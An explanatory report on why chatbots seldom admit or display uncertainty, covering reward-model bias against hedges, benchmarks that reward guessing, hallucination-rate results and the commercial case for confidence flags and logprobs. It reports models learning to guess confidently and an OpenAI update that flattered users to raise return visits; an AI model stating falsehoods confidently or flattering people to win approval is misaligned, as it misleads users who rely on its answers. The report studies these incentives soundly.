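Training on human feedback starts with raters, who compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The company uses their choices to train a reward model, which scores answers. In the usual design, the gap between two scores predicts how often raters would choose the higher-scoring answer: 50% for no gap, 73% for one point and 95% for three points. The language model then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Raters never see most of these answers, so quirks of the reward model can affect the language model as much as the raters' preferences do.

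In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for a bias against doubt at several points in this process. They first had nine finished models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta answer 284 multiple-choice questions under 49 instructions. With the plainest instruction, at most about 5% of answers contained words of certainty or doubt. Most of the other instructions asked for such words, and six of the nine models then expressed certainty significantly more often than doubt. Only 53% of the answers that expressed certainty were right.

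They then compared versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 from different stages of training. The version trained only to predict text and the version also trained on example answers both used more words of doubt than of certainty. The version trained on human feedback used more words of certainty than of doubt. So the change happened at the feedback stage, at least in this family of models.

To find out why, Zhou and colleagues examined an openly available reward model and four collections of comparisons used to train it. In a separate test, they showed 25 people only the beginning of an answer about a capital city and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up.

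| | Plain statement | Words of certainty | Words of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | "It's Nouakchott" | "I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott" | "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott" |
| Average score from the reward model | 4.03 | 0.82 | −1.86 |
| Frequency in texts that raters chose | – | 2.72% | 4.47% |
| Frequency in texts that raters rejected | – | 2.95% | 5.02% |
| People who would rely on the answer | about 90% | about 90% | about 10% |

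The raters' bias was small. They rejected about 53% of the texts that expressed doubt, but also about 52% of those that expressed certainty, so they weren't rewarding bold claims. *The Polite Liar* (2025) makes the stronger claim that raters' choices reward confidence as well as penalize restraint. These figures support the claim about a penalty but not the claim about a reward. The difference hardly matters for the user. People relied on plain statements as much as on emphatic ones, so a model can sound confident just by dropping its hedges, without ever writing "I'm certain".

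The reward model favored plain statements much more strongly than the raters did. It scored a plain statement 5.89 points above an expression of doubt, and in the usual reward model design, a gap that large predicts that raters would choose the plain statement more than 99% of the time. The 99% isn't directly comparable with the 53%, because the texts in the collections also differed in content, while the reward model was scoring openings such as "I think it's". However, training depends on the scores, so a bias barely visible in the raters' choices could still have a large effect on the model.

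The raters may also have rejected more of the hedged texts because those texts were wrong more often. When Zhou and colleagues tested the finished models, 32% of the answers that expressed doubt were right, compared with 53% of those that expressed certainty. The texts in the collections may have followed the same pattern, and counting words can't show whether raters disliked the hedging or the mistakes.

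*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) avoids this problem for reward models with an experiment on RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer. The researchers made two copies of the same answer and added a high confidence score to one and a low score to the other. The reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with high confidence, even when the answer was the worse one. Accuracy can't explain this, because the two copies were otherwise identical. However, the experiment tested numerical scores rather than ordinary hedges, and neither paper tested the reward models behind the chatbots of 2026.

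Raters also differ from users, who may have to live with an AI's mistakes. Zhou and colleagues simulated such consequences in a 50-question game. Players gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and learned the result each time. When the AI's wording matched its accuracy, players made the right decision 97% of the time. Other players saw five confident mistakes in the first 20 questions. Although the wording matched the AI's accuracy again in the remaining 30, these players decided correctly only 86% of the time. Players who had instead seen five right answers with needless hedges recovered to 98%.

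Each group had only 25 people, so the exact figures are uncertain, but they are consistent with the betting experiment by Dhuliawala and colleagues. False confidence does lasting damage when people discover it. It may harm a chatbot company much less, because users seldom learn which answers were wrong.

### Rewards for being right

Companies also train reasoning models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. Suppose the model earns one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) points out that this reward doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence. A model with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.6 points on average whether it writes "60% sure" or "99% sure". The reward therefore encourages neither higher stated confidence nor more accurate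 stated confidence.

The same paper analyses rewards that do depend on stated confidence. Under one of its formulas, a model scores best on average by stating its true chance of being right, but it loses fewer points by overstating that chance than by understating it. When the formula's setting k is 9 and the true chance is 60%, stating 80% loses about 0.015 points on average, while stating 40% loses about 0.022. A model that is unsure of its own chances would therefore score better by erring on the high side. A company could adopt a reward that favours honesty and still slightly encourage overconfidence.

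Rewarding only correct answers also encourages models to guess, because "I don't know" earns the same as a wrong answer. Most tests of AI models have the same flaw.

### Why guessing pays on most tests

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses this flaw to explain why chatbots keep confidently stating falsehoods. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI. The team asked the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

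Kalai and colleagues attribute some of a model's wrong answers to its first stage of training. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the researchers expect a model fresh from this stage to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The model could still learn later to say when it doesn't know, but they argue that the way developers grade models discourages this.

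Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a guess averages 0.6 points and "I don't know" scores zero. Even a random guess at someone's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, averages slightly more than zero. Now suppose a wrong answer loses three points and "I don't know" still scores zero. The guess then averages 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so the model should decline to answer. Under this rule, answering beats declining only if the chance of being right is above 75%, because at 75% the expected gain of 0.75 equals the expected loss of 0.25 × 3.

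In general, if a model should answer only when its confidence is above some threshold t, an error has to cost t/(1 − t) points. That is one point for a threshold of 50%, three for 75% and nine for 90%. (The paper prints a penalty of two for 75%, but its own formula gives three.)

Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as simply right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". These included GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, two sets of very hard academic questions, and SWE-bench, where a model's software repairs must pass a set of tests. The exception was WildBench, where a language model rates each answer from 1 to 10. Even there, the grading instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing invented facts.

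*Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's article about the paper, compares two of the company's small reasoning models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The first three rows of the table are OpenAI's figures, and the others are derived from them.

| Per 100 questions | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong | 26 | 75 |
| No answer | 52 | 1 |
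| Share right when the model answered | 46% | 24% |
| Score if errors cost nothing | 22 | 24 |
| Score if errors cost one point | −4 | −51 |
| Score if errors cost three points | −56 | −201 |

When only right answers count, the older o4-mini scores two points higher than the newer model, although it made almost three times as many mistakes. Any substantial penalty for errors reverses the order. But a net score isn't enough on its own, because if the penalty is large enough, a program that answered "I don't know" to everything would score zero and beat both models. Both models might also have declined to answer more often if they had been told that errors would lose points.

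OpenAI concludes that scoreboards based only on accuracy motivate developers to build models that guess. This is more direct evidence than anything in the preference studies, because it comes from a company describing incentives in its own industry. The explanation is also convenient for OpenAI, since it puts much of the blame on tests that the whole industry uses. OpenAI's example shows that developers can resist the pressure: it accepted a two-point loss in accuracy on a small model in exchange for about a third as many errors. That loss is modest, though, and a company might hesitate to make the same trade with its flagship model.

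Kalai and colleagues don't think adding a test for made-up facts would solve the problem while the main benchmarks still reward guessing. They want those benchmarks to state in each question how confident a model should be before answering, such as more than 75%, and the penalty for a wrong answer. A model that estimated its chances of being right accurately could then do best at every threshold, answering more questions at 50% than at 90%. Without a stated threshold, developers have to decide how cautious to make the model, and no single level of caution will suit every test.

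### Tests that deduct points for errors

Some tests already treat "I don't know" differently from a mistake. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* sorted answers into correct, incorrect and not attempted, and reported that the reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview left more questions unattempted than GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, also deducts points for wrong guesses in AA-Omniscience, its set of 6,000 questions on business, health, law, software and other subjects. The paper *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) presents this penalty as the test's distinguishing feature.

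The test adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives zero for declining, so scores run from −100 to 100. By Kalai's formula, a one-point penalty means a model should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. A model that is 55% sure of a drug dose should answer, although a hospital would probably want it to decline. The test doesn't quite follow Kalai's advice to state the penalty. A prompt reproduced in *Beyond Confidence* (2026) includes an instruction that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly, but not how much better.

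Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread because it is the share of wrong answers among only the questions that the model didn't get right. A model that answered 90 of 100 questions correctly and the other ten wrongly would have a hallucination rate of 100%, because it didn't decline to answer any of those ten.

In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro took first place on AA-Omniscience with a hallucination rate of 88%, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. It displaced Claude 4.1 Opus, which had one of the lowest hallucination rates but got only 36% of the questions right. Even with the benchmark's penalty for wrong answers, a model that knew more could beat a more careful one.

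A year later, the leading model got many answers right and few wrong. At the start of November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54 points, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Carbon's hallucination rate was 11%, and another Gemini 4 model, Argon, had a rate of 4%. These figures imply that Carbon got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, while Fable 5.1 got 68% right and about 22% wrong. If only right answers had counted, Fable 5.1 would have beaten Carbon by about nine points.

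In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed the questions that had become too easy. This change probably explains little of Google's improvement, because the hallucination rate depends only on questions that a model fails to answer correctly.

OpenAI has also improved, though less. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a rate of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, which also answered more questions correctly. The 92% rate is consistent with the overconfidence Sánchez found in GPT-5.6 Sol.

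Anthropic moved in the other direction between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that accuracy had risen from 65.4% to 67.2% and the hallucination rate from 63.6% to 72.6%, while the net score stayed level. Per 1,000 questions, that is about 18 more right answers and 18 more wrong ones, which cancel out when each wrong answer loses one point. If each lost three points, Fable 5 would have scored higher, with about −6 points per 1,000 questions against −42 for Fable 5.1.

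Another Anthropic model, Mythos 5.1, shows the same pattern. In the model's system card (the safety and test report released with it), Anthropic writes that Mythos 5.1 declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5 and gives more right and more wrong answers. Its net score is slightly lower.

Anthropic's reporting of a net score is a change from the practice Kalai and colleagues criticized. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web version of part of Anthropic's report on an earlier model, Mythos Preview, describes right answers minus wrong ones as the key measure on three factual tests, including AA-Omniscience. On Anthropic's internal test, 100Q-Hard, the model got 60.1% right and was unsure of 12.9%, which leaves 27% wrong and a net score of about 33. OpenAI took its comparison of the two small models from its system card for GPT-5. So at least two leading companies have published measures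 that distinguish wrong answers from admissions of not knowing. The Gemini results above come from Artificial Analysis rather than Google.

Such measures still count for little in overall rankings. Artificial Analysis replaced three older tests in version 4.0 of its main index, including one of general knowledge and one of competition mathematics. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that AA-Omniscience was among the replacements. By June 2026, it was one of ten tests in the index. Claude Fable 5 led AA-Omniscience that month with 40 points, seven more than the previous leader (Artificial Analysis, 2026). But The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* attributes the lead mainly to higher accuracy rather than fewer hallucinations.

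The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Claude Opus 5 later topped the whole index, even though it answered more often when unsure and its hallucination rate had risen to 50%. A model can evidently still rank first overall while guessing half the time when it should decline.

Artificial Analysis lists nearly 40 evaluations, and only two of the short descriptions mention hallucination: those for AA-Omniscience and Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work. In Harvey LAB-AA, a document that meets every other requirement gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination. A memo that flags a gap can therefore score higher than one that fills it with an invented case. But a model that declines the whole task presumably gets no credit either, so guessing scores no worse than declining.

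### Confident wording and missing displays

Raters and benchmarks judge the text that a model writes. A product could colour uncertain words or print "30%" beside a weak guess without changing that text, and no ordinary benchmark would deduct points for it. The model could still guess on every question and get credit for each correct guess. Accuracy scores even give a company a reason to prefer such a display to abstention, because only abstaining lowers the score. Benchmarks can therefore help explain why chatbots rarely answer "I don't know", but not why they show no confidence figure beside their answers.

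Human preference could work against an uncertainty display more directly if a company tested one and users disliked it. Evidence on whether users dislike such displays is mixed. Kim and colleagues found that the phrase "I'm not sure, but" made people less keen to use an AI search tool, while Do and colleagues found that people preferred coloured answers to plain ones.

Training can also make confidence figures less useful. Stated confidence is especially vulnerable because it is part of the text that a reward model scores, and in the RewardBench experiment, reward models gave higher scores to responses that stated high confidence, whatever the answer. Measures that don't depend on the model's wording avoid this bias, but feedback training can still distort them, as Tian and colleagues found with token probabilities.

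Nobody has traced this whole chain in a commercial product, from raters' choices to a company's decision not to release a confidence display. But if the chain exists, the technical and commercial explanations for that decision overlap. A company could truthfully say that its confidence figures are too inaccurate to show, even though training its model to give answers that raters prefer had helped make them inaccurate.

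## What would showing uncertainty cost a company, and why do some products show it?

In September 2025, OpenAI published a paper on why language models hallucinate. Wei Xing, a researcher at the University of Sheffield, soon argued in *The Conversation* that the paper's proposed remedy would kill ChatGPT as a product. Xing argued that if ChatGPT said "I don't know" to even 30% of questions, people used to getting an answer every time would soon leave. Xing also argued that the extra computing would be very expensive for a service with millions of questions a day, because a system has to consider several possible answers to estimate its own uncertainty.

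Xing reports that in an air-quality project in Salt Lake City, people engaged less with displays that flagged uncertain measurements than with confident readings, even when the confident readings turned out to be wrong. The article gives no figures for this.

### Where does 30% come from?

Xing calls 30% a conservative estimate based on the OpenAI paper's analysis of uncertain facts in training text, but the paper contains no such estimate. The 30% in the paper is a score that no model had yet reached on Humanity's Last Exam. The closest figure to Xing's estimate is the 20% in Kalai and colleagues' birthday example, which is hypothetical and concerns a model that has completed only its first stage of training. The paper doesn't estimate how many ChatGPT questions are about rare facts, and many requests, such as rewriting an email, aren't about facts. How often a chatbot should decline also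 depends on how sure it has to be before it answers.

Kalai and colleagues also mention ways to admit doubt other than saying "I don't know", such as hedging, leaving out details and asking the user a question. A model unsure of a date could write "sometime in autumn" instead of "September 30", and the answer would still be useful to someone planning a party. They are less keen on exact probabilities in conversation, which can sound odd, as in their example "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th".

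An uncertainty display marks the answer but still shows all of it, so a user who wants a guess gets one. This greatly weakens Xing's objection, but it also protects the user less than withholding the answer would. Kalai and colleagues think withholding a doubtful answer may often be better, particularly from people who ignore low-confidence warnings.

### How much do people dislike refusals?

Newer evidence on refusals themselves supports Xing. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 American adults each saw 18 questions and rated an AI's replies from 1 to 5. Half of the answers were true and half were false. One group always got an answer. In the other groups, two or four of the 18 replies were refusals, with or without a short reason.

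People were least satisfied with refusals, which averaged about 1.2 when the AI gave no reason. True answers scored about 0.75 points higher than false ones, and the two kinds together scored about 1.9 points higher than refusals. So false answers scored roughly 1.6 points higher than refusals. People also rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones, so not everyone had simply believed them.

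When the AI refused only twice, adding a reason such as "as I found conflicting information" raised satisfaction with the refusals slightly, from 1.23 to 1.91. With four refusals, the rise was not statistically significant. People also rated the AI's other answers as no more accurate than those of an AI that never refused.

Across all 18 replies, satisfaction averaged 3.38 without refusals and 3.21 with two explained refusals, a difference that was barely statistically significant. The experiment didn't test refusal rates above 22%, so the effect of Xing's 30% can only be estimated roughly. If three in ten replies were unexplained refusals, the average would fall to about 2.7, assuming that satisfaction with the other answers stayed the same, as it did in the experiment.

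That is a substantial drop, but a satisfaction score doesn't measure whether people would stop using a product. The participants hadn't chosen the questions and had no stake in the answers. They gave their ratings before learning which answers were false. Someone who had learned from an accountant that an answer about tax was false might rate a refusal more highly.

The measured penalty is smaller for marks and hedges that leave the answer in place. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the phrase "I'm not sure, but" made people somewhat less keen to use the system. The labels and percentages that Warren and colleagues tested had no significant effect.

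### The computing bill

Xing's point about computation is correct for methods that check whether repeated answers agree, but not for methods that use token probabilities or small programs, such as SpanUQ, that read the model's internal states.

In OpenAI's article about the paper, Kalai and colleagues also argue that a model can recognize its limits without a great deal of computing, because being calibrated takes much less computation than being accurate. For example, a small model with no Māori can easily identify a question in Māori as one it can't answer, whereas a model with some Māori has to estimate its confidence. This argument is theoretical, and OpenAI gives no cost figure for it.

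A company can also save the expensive method for the questions that need it most. If a chatbot wrote ten answers to one in every 20 questions and one answer to each of the others, its total output would rise by about 45%. That would still be expensive for a free service, but a company could charge for the feature or run it only when the user presses a button, as Google did with Gemini's double-check. Cost explains why a chatbot doesn't compare ten answers to every question, but not why it lacks a cheap display of uncertainty or an expensive one for paying customers.

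### When would a flag pay for itself?

The larger drawback may be that the flags annoy users. An invented example helps to show when a company would find them worthwhile. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and flags 195 answers, 60 wrong and 135 right. The flags catch 60% of the mistakes but also mark 15% of the right answers. SpanUQ did about as well in its test against human judgments.

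If the company loses a little goodwill, *a*, with each flag and gains *v* from each mistake the user avoids, it gains 60*v* and loses 195*a* in total. Flagging therefore benefits the company only if *v* is more than 3.25 times *a* (195/60).

This assumes that users would otherwise have discovered every mistake. If they would have discovered only a quarter, 45 of the 60 mistakes would have done the company no harm, and flagging would protect it from only 15. The break-even point would rise to 195/15, so averting one of those 15 mistakes must be worth 13 times the annoyance of a flag.

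| Assumption | Flags per 1,000 answers | Averted mistakes that would have hurt the company | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users would notice every mistake | 195 | 60 | 3.25 |
| Users would notice a quarter | 195 | 15 | 13 |
| A quarter, and half the flags on wrong answers have no effect | 195 | 7.5 | 26 |
| A quarter, with 20 wrong answers instead of 100 | 159 | 3 | 53 |

The last row assumes a better chatbot with an equally good flag. The flag still catches 60% of the mistakes, or 12, and still falls on 15% of the right answers, or 147, so 147 of the 159 flags are now false alarms. Unless uncertainty scores improve along with the models, better models make flags harder to justify commercially.

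The break-even point is lower for users than for the company, because a mistake that leads a user to a wrong decision harms them even if they never notice it. Suppose avoiding a mistake is worth eight times the annoyance of a flag to the user, and the same to the company if the user would have noticed the mistake. Flags then leave the user better off, since their break-even point is 3.25, but leave the company worse off, since its break-even point is 13. This can happen without anyone at the company wanting to deceive users. If the company judges features by how users respond, it doesn't count the mistakes they never discover.

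The example also treats every flag as equally annoying, although someone who checks a flagged answer and finds a real mistake may be grateful. It assumes, too, that a flag doesn't reduce the harm to the company from mistakes people make anyway. In the betting experiment by Dhuliawala and colleagues, confident mistakes damaged trust, so a mistake that came with a warning might do the company less harm. Correcting these two assumptions would lower the break-even ratio, as would counting customers who chose the product because of its flags. Including the computing cost and the risk that people check unflagged answers less would raise it.

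Experiments on people can't yet settle whether flagging uncertainty is worthwhile for real products. Kim's four hedges lowered people's wish to use the system by a total of 0.34 points, or about 0.085 each. In Warren's experiment, willingness to use the chatbot was 1.82 points lower after an answer people knew to be wrong than after one they knew to be right. That drop is about 21 times the drop per hedge, enough to justify the flag even if users notice only a quarter of the mistakes. But Warren's participants had seen only one answer. If one mistake among eight answers did an eighth of the damage, the ratio would be about 2.7, and the flag wouldn't be justified even if users noticed every mistake. The two studies also used different questions and scales, so even this wide range is only a rough guide.

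The example depends heavily on the share of mistakes that users notice, which is probably lowest among a chatbot's keenest users. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment on searching for information with a chatbot, people who trusted chatbots more were less likely to open other sources. People who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot were more likely to open sources that weren't AI tools. Checking those sources is good for users but could be bad for the company, because a flag might send people to another company's search engine. These findings are correlations, and the experiment didn't test flags.

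An unnoticed mistake can still become expensive later if a customer, a journalist or a court discovers it. Legal costs aside, though, a company may have the least commercial reason to flag the errors that users most need help finding.

### What companies have said and measured

There is very little direct evidence that this calculation has kept confidence displays out of chatbots. No public document shows a company rejecting one because it would lose users, and none of the large chatbot companies appears to have published a test of whether such a display drives people away. The available evidence is about how companies judge other changes.

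The best evidence comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. By April 2025, OpenAI had come to treat the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT daily or weekly as an important measure. To help choose between several versions of an update to GPT-4o, it ran an A/B test, which gave different versions to different users. People preferred a version called HH and were more likely to return to it each day.

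The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH flattered people and was too eager to keep them talking. OpenAI released it anyway on a Friday. Users complained loudly about the flattery, and by Sunday the company had decided to withdraw HH. It flattered users because its training had given too much weight to conversations that users liked.

In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the newer, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. An OpenAI spokesperson defended the company's attention to return visits, saying they show ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to.

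This shows that return rates can outweigh the objections of OpenAI's own staff, so a confidence display that lowered those rates slightly would have been hard to get approved. But the dispute was about flattery, and nobody quoted in the investigation mentions uncertainty displays. HH also won its test but lasted only a weekend, which shows how badly a short test can predict what users will think.

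In its account of the episode, OpenAI says it looks at thumbs up or down, choices between two answers side by side, and patterns of use in these tests. All of these can register annoyance immediately, but they register a wrong answer only if the user recognizes it while the test is running. If an uncertainty warning saved someone from a bad decision three weeks later, that benefit would not appear in the results.

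GitHub's measures for its coding assistant are somewhat better in this respect. *The road to better completions* mentions acceptance rates, delays, how often the tool shows a suggestion, and how many characters programmers accept and keep. Marking doubtful code might lower the acceptance rate, but it would have little effect on the number of characters kept if it stopped programmers from accepting code they would soon have deleted.

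Coding assistants can also leave out doubtful suggestions instead of marking them. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) cites a 2022 study in which developers rejected about 70% of the suggestions GitHub Copilot showed them. When so many suggestions are unwanted, a tool that can predict rejection is improved more by withholding them than by marking them with a colour. The 70% figure is old, and newer assistants that write whole features don't work by offering a few words at a time. But for autocomplete, the benefit of withholding suggestions explains fairly well why a company might use uncertainty without displaying it.

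OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has come closer to Xing's argument. In an interview on the website of Salesforce, a business software company, he said that much of the value of these systems is related to the fact that they hallucinate, because the same ability lets them come up with new ideas. A company could train a model to say only what it is 100% sure of, but "it won't have the magic that people like so much." Altman is in a position to know what customers want, but he was describing a model that withholds any answer it is unsure of. A model that displayed its uncertainty could still give creative answers. Altman also said that people want models to be factual when they ask for facts.

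Another OpenAI manager, Kevin Weil, has described work in the opposite direction. The Decoder reports that the company was trying to make GPT-5 less confident with scientists, so that it would offer "something to consider" rather than the answer. OpenAI may have started with scientists because, by the reasoning in the break-even example, false confidence would cost it more with them than with people who never check. Scientists test ideas for a living and would discover many of the mistakes. Weil's own reason is simpler. He says researchers trying out ideas on a colleague are usually wrong, and GPT-5 should be like that colleague rather than an oracle.

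People also leave out uncertainty when they have no AI product to sell. *Why Authors Don't Visualize Uncertainty* (2019) surveyed people who make charts. Nearly half had planned to show uncertainty in at least one chart during the previous year but didn't. Asked why, 62% said they didn't want to confuse or overwhelm viewers, 47% didn't have the information, and 26% didn't know how to calculate it. Only 17% said they didn't want to make the data seem questionable, though some may have been reluctant to admit this. A designer at an AI company could leave out a confidence figure for the same reasons, without thinking about revenue.

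### Products that do show confidence

If commercial incentives always worked against showing uncertainty, companies wouldn't do it anywhere. Several kinds of product have done it for years.

| Product | Who bears the cost of an error | How the user can check | What the product shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document extraction | The business that bought it | Look at the page | A score for each item |
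| Speech transcription | The business or listener | Play the recording | A score for each word, or a label on the transcript |
| Rain forecast | The person who gets wet | Wait a day | A percentage |
| Home-value estimate | The buyer or seller | Wait for a sale | A range |
| General chatbot | Mostly the user | Search, if at all | A general warning |

Document extraction fits the break-even example best. Amazon's Textract, which reads scanned forms and invoices, returns a confidence score from 0 to 100 with each item. Amazon advises customers to set a minimum score that suits their purpose, higher for financial decisions, and to have a person check doubtful items.

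These customers pay for both the mistakes and the checking, so they can work out what a flag is worth. Suppose a firm processes 1,000 invoices with the same error and flag rates as the example, and a clerk's check costs 50 cents. Checking every invoice costs $500. Checking only the 195 flagged ones costs $97.50 but misses 40 mistakes. If fixing a mistake costs between about $1.60 and $10, checking only the flagged invoices is cheaper than checking all or none of them. Above $10, the firm can raise the minimum score and check more invoices.

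The flag saves 805 checks for a firm that would otherwise check every invoice. Its false alarms add no work, because the clerk would have checked those invoices anyway. Most chatbot users now check little, so every flag gives them extra work. This difference may matter more than who pays for the errors. It also suggests that flags would sell better to law firms or hospitals, whose staff already have to verify an AI's work, than to people asking about recipes.

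Transcription services produce ordinary text, as chatbots do, and some of them show uncertainty. Amazon's gives developers a confidence score for every word. Apple has shown iPhone owners the words "low confidence" above some voicemail transcripts. So a consumer company can label free text as doubtful, in a product used by millions of people, without apparent commercial harm.

The voicemail label has some advantages that a chatbot lacks. A bad transcript is often obvious gibberish, so the label reveals little that the reader wouldn't have noticed. The reader can also check the transcript against the recording, which is one tap away and lasts a few seconds. Because there is only one correct version of what the caller said, a low probability on a word usually means that the system may have transcribed it wrong, not that another word would have worked as well. This makes the scores more useful,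 whatever the company's motives.

A company can display a probability and still skew it to suit its customers. In *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), Nate Silver reports that when the Weather Channel gave a 20% chance of rain, it had rained only about 5% of the time. The Weather Channel admitted that it did this on purpose. People blame the forecaster when unexpected rain gets them wet, but hardly mind carrying an umbrella on a dry day. Forecasts from the National Weather Service, a government agency with no advertisers, matched the frequency of rain much more closely.

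Silver also describes commercial forecasters changing a 50% chance of rain to 40% or 60%, because 50% might strike customers as indecisive. Both habits follow from the mistakes that customers notice and the tone they like. A chatbot company might similarly understate its confidence figures, as Warren and colleagues recommend for the sake of trust, and avoid figures near 50% because they sound unhelpful. An outside test of calibration would reveal the first habit fairly easily, as it did with rain.

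Weather forecasters had strong reasons to show probabilities. Everyone knows that tomorrow's weather is uncertain, and everyone later sees how it turned out. Government forecasters have published chances of rain since the 1960s, so a private company that offered only "rain" or "no rain" would have looked worse than the free alternative. Chatbot companies have no public competitor that shows uncertainty in this way.

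The idea that companies show uncertainty when they have to pay for mistakes is harder to apply to house prices. Zillow, an American property website, estimates home values and has published a range beside each estimate. It has put its typical error at around 2% for homes on the market and around 7% for others. For an unlisted home valued at $400,000, a 7% error is $28,000, and half of such estimates would be off by more.

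When an owner relies on a poor estimate, the owner bears the loss, not Zillow. For a few years Zillow also bore such losses, because it bought and resold homes. It announced in November 2021 that it would close that business, after writing down the value of its houses by about $304 million in one quarter, and its chief executive said that prices had been far harder to forecast than expected. But Zillow had published ranges long before it bought any houses, so its own losses can't be the reason it published them.

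A likelier reason is that many of its readers can spot a bad estimate. An owner knows about the new kitchen or the damp cellar, and the company can point to the range when the owner complains. A range also annoys people less than a flag would. Every home gets a range, so there are no false alarms, and readers who want one figure can ignore it.

These products differ from chatbots in several ways, so they are limited evidence of companies' motives. Their users can usually recognize or check an error, as the break-even example would predict. But their outputs are also short or fixed, and a company can check them against a known answer, whether an invoice, a recording, a day's weather or a sale. That makes their confidence figures easier to calibrate as well as easier to sell. A better comparison would change only the customer, for example by offering the same flags in a free chatbot and in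 a version for accountants who must check every figure. No company seems to have published such a comparison.

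## Why have AI companies stopped giving developers token probabilities?

Developers outside an AI company need token probabilities (logprobs) to colour the doubtful words in a chatbot's answer, and for a closed model they can get them only through the company's API. OpenAI and Google both encouraged developers to use logprobs, then withdrew them from many of their newest models. Several OpenAI models apparently still return them when a developer turns reasoning off, and both companies now offer a separate service that returns probabilities for narrow questions.

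Neither company has explained the change in detail, so their motives mostly have to be inferred. Possible reasons are that logprobs can leak facts about how a model is built, can help a rival imitate it, and mean little once a model has reasoned its way to an answer. Looking at which models still provide logprobs helps in choosing between these explanations.

### OpenAI ties logprobs to reasoning

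Even before reasoning models, developers could get token probabilities for only some models. In 2023, Tian and colleagues could not get log probabilities (logprobs) for many closed models. OpenAI published its logprobs tutorial that December, when its API returned the logprob of each token and of up to five alternatives.

One example in the tutorial sorts headlines into four categories. GPT-4o mini classified a story about a new smartphone as "Technology" with certainty. For a story about a tennis champion's debut with a symphony orchestra, it gave "Art" a probability of 97% and "Sports" 1%. OpenAI suggested accepting the category automatically when its probability is above a threshold and sending less certain headlines to a person. The company has since archived the tutorial, noting that it may refer to outdated models.

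OpenAI's reasoning models, starting with o1-preview, have not returned token log probabilities (logprobs), according to a forum user in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* The developer who started that thread had used logprobs to judge how far to trust answers drawn from a set of documents, but had to remove them after switching from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini and asked what else could provide a confidence score. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, another user quotes the API's error message: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models."

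Logprobs then became partly available again. Users in the same thread tested GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.3-codex and 5.4, which let developers turn reasoning off, and all four returned the logprob of the chosen token. Asking for two or more alternatives caused a server error on every model except GPT-5.1. One user later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4, but the same request still failed on GPT-5.4 mini. These failures look like faults rather than policy, because the API returned a general apology instead of a refusal.

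OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for logprobs whenever reasoning is on. Developers can turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra, so these models should still be able to return logprobs. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason, so they can't. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) confirms that Astra doesn't support logprobs. Its entry for GPT-6.2, released on November 17, mentions changes to how the API preserves reasoning and handles instructions but doesn't mention logprobs, so it's unclear whether the old rule still applies.

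### Google's stops and starts

Google has been more erratic. In *Get logprobs at output token level*, a developer who tried an early version reached the daily limit after three requests, and another found that several newer models refused requests for logprobs. In July 2025, Dong announced official support for logprobs on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for businesses. Around October 24, apparently of the same year, Gemini 2.5 stopped returning logprobs through Google's simpler Gemini API, though it still returned them through Vertex AI. Developers in *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models* found that code that had worked the day before now produced an error, and they could find no announcement of the change.

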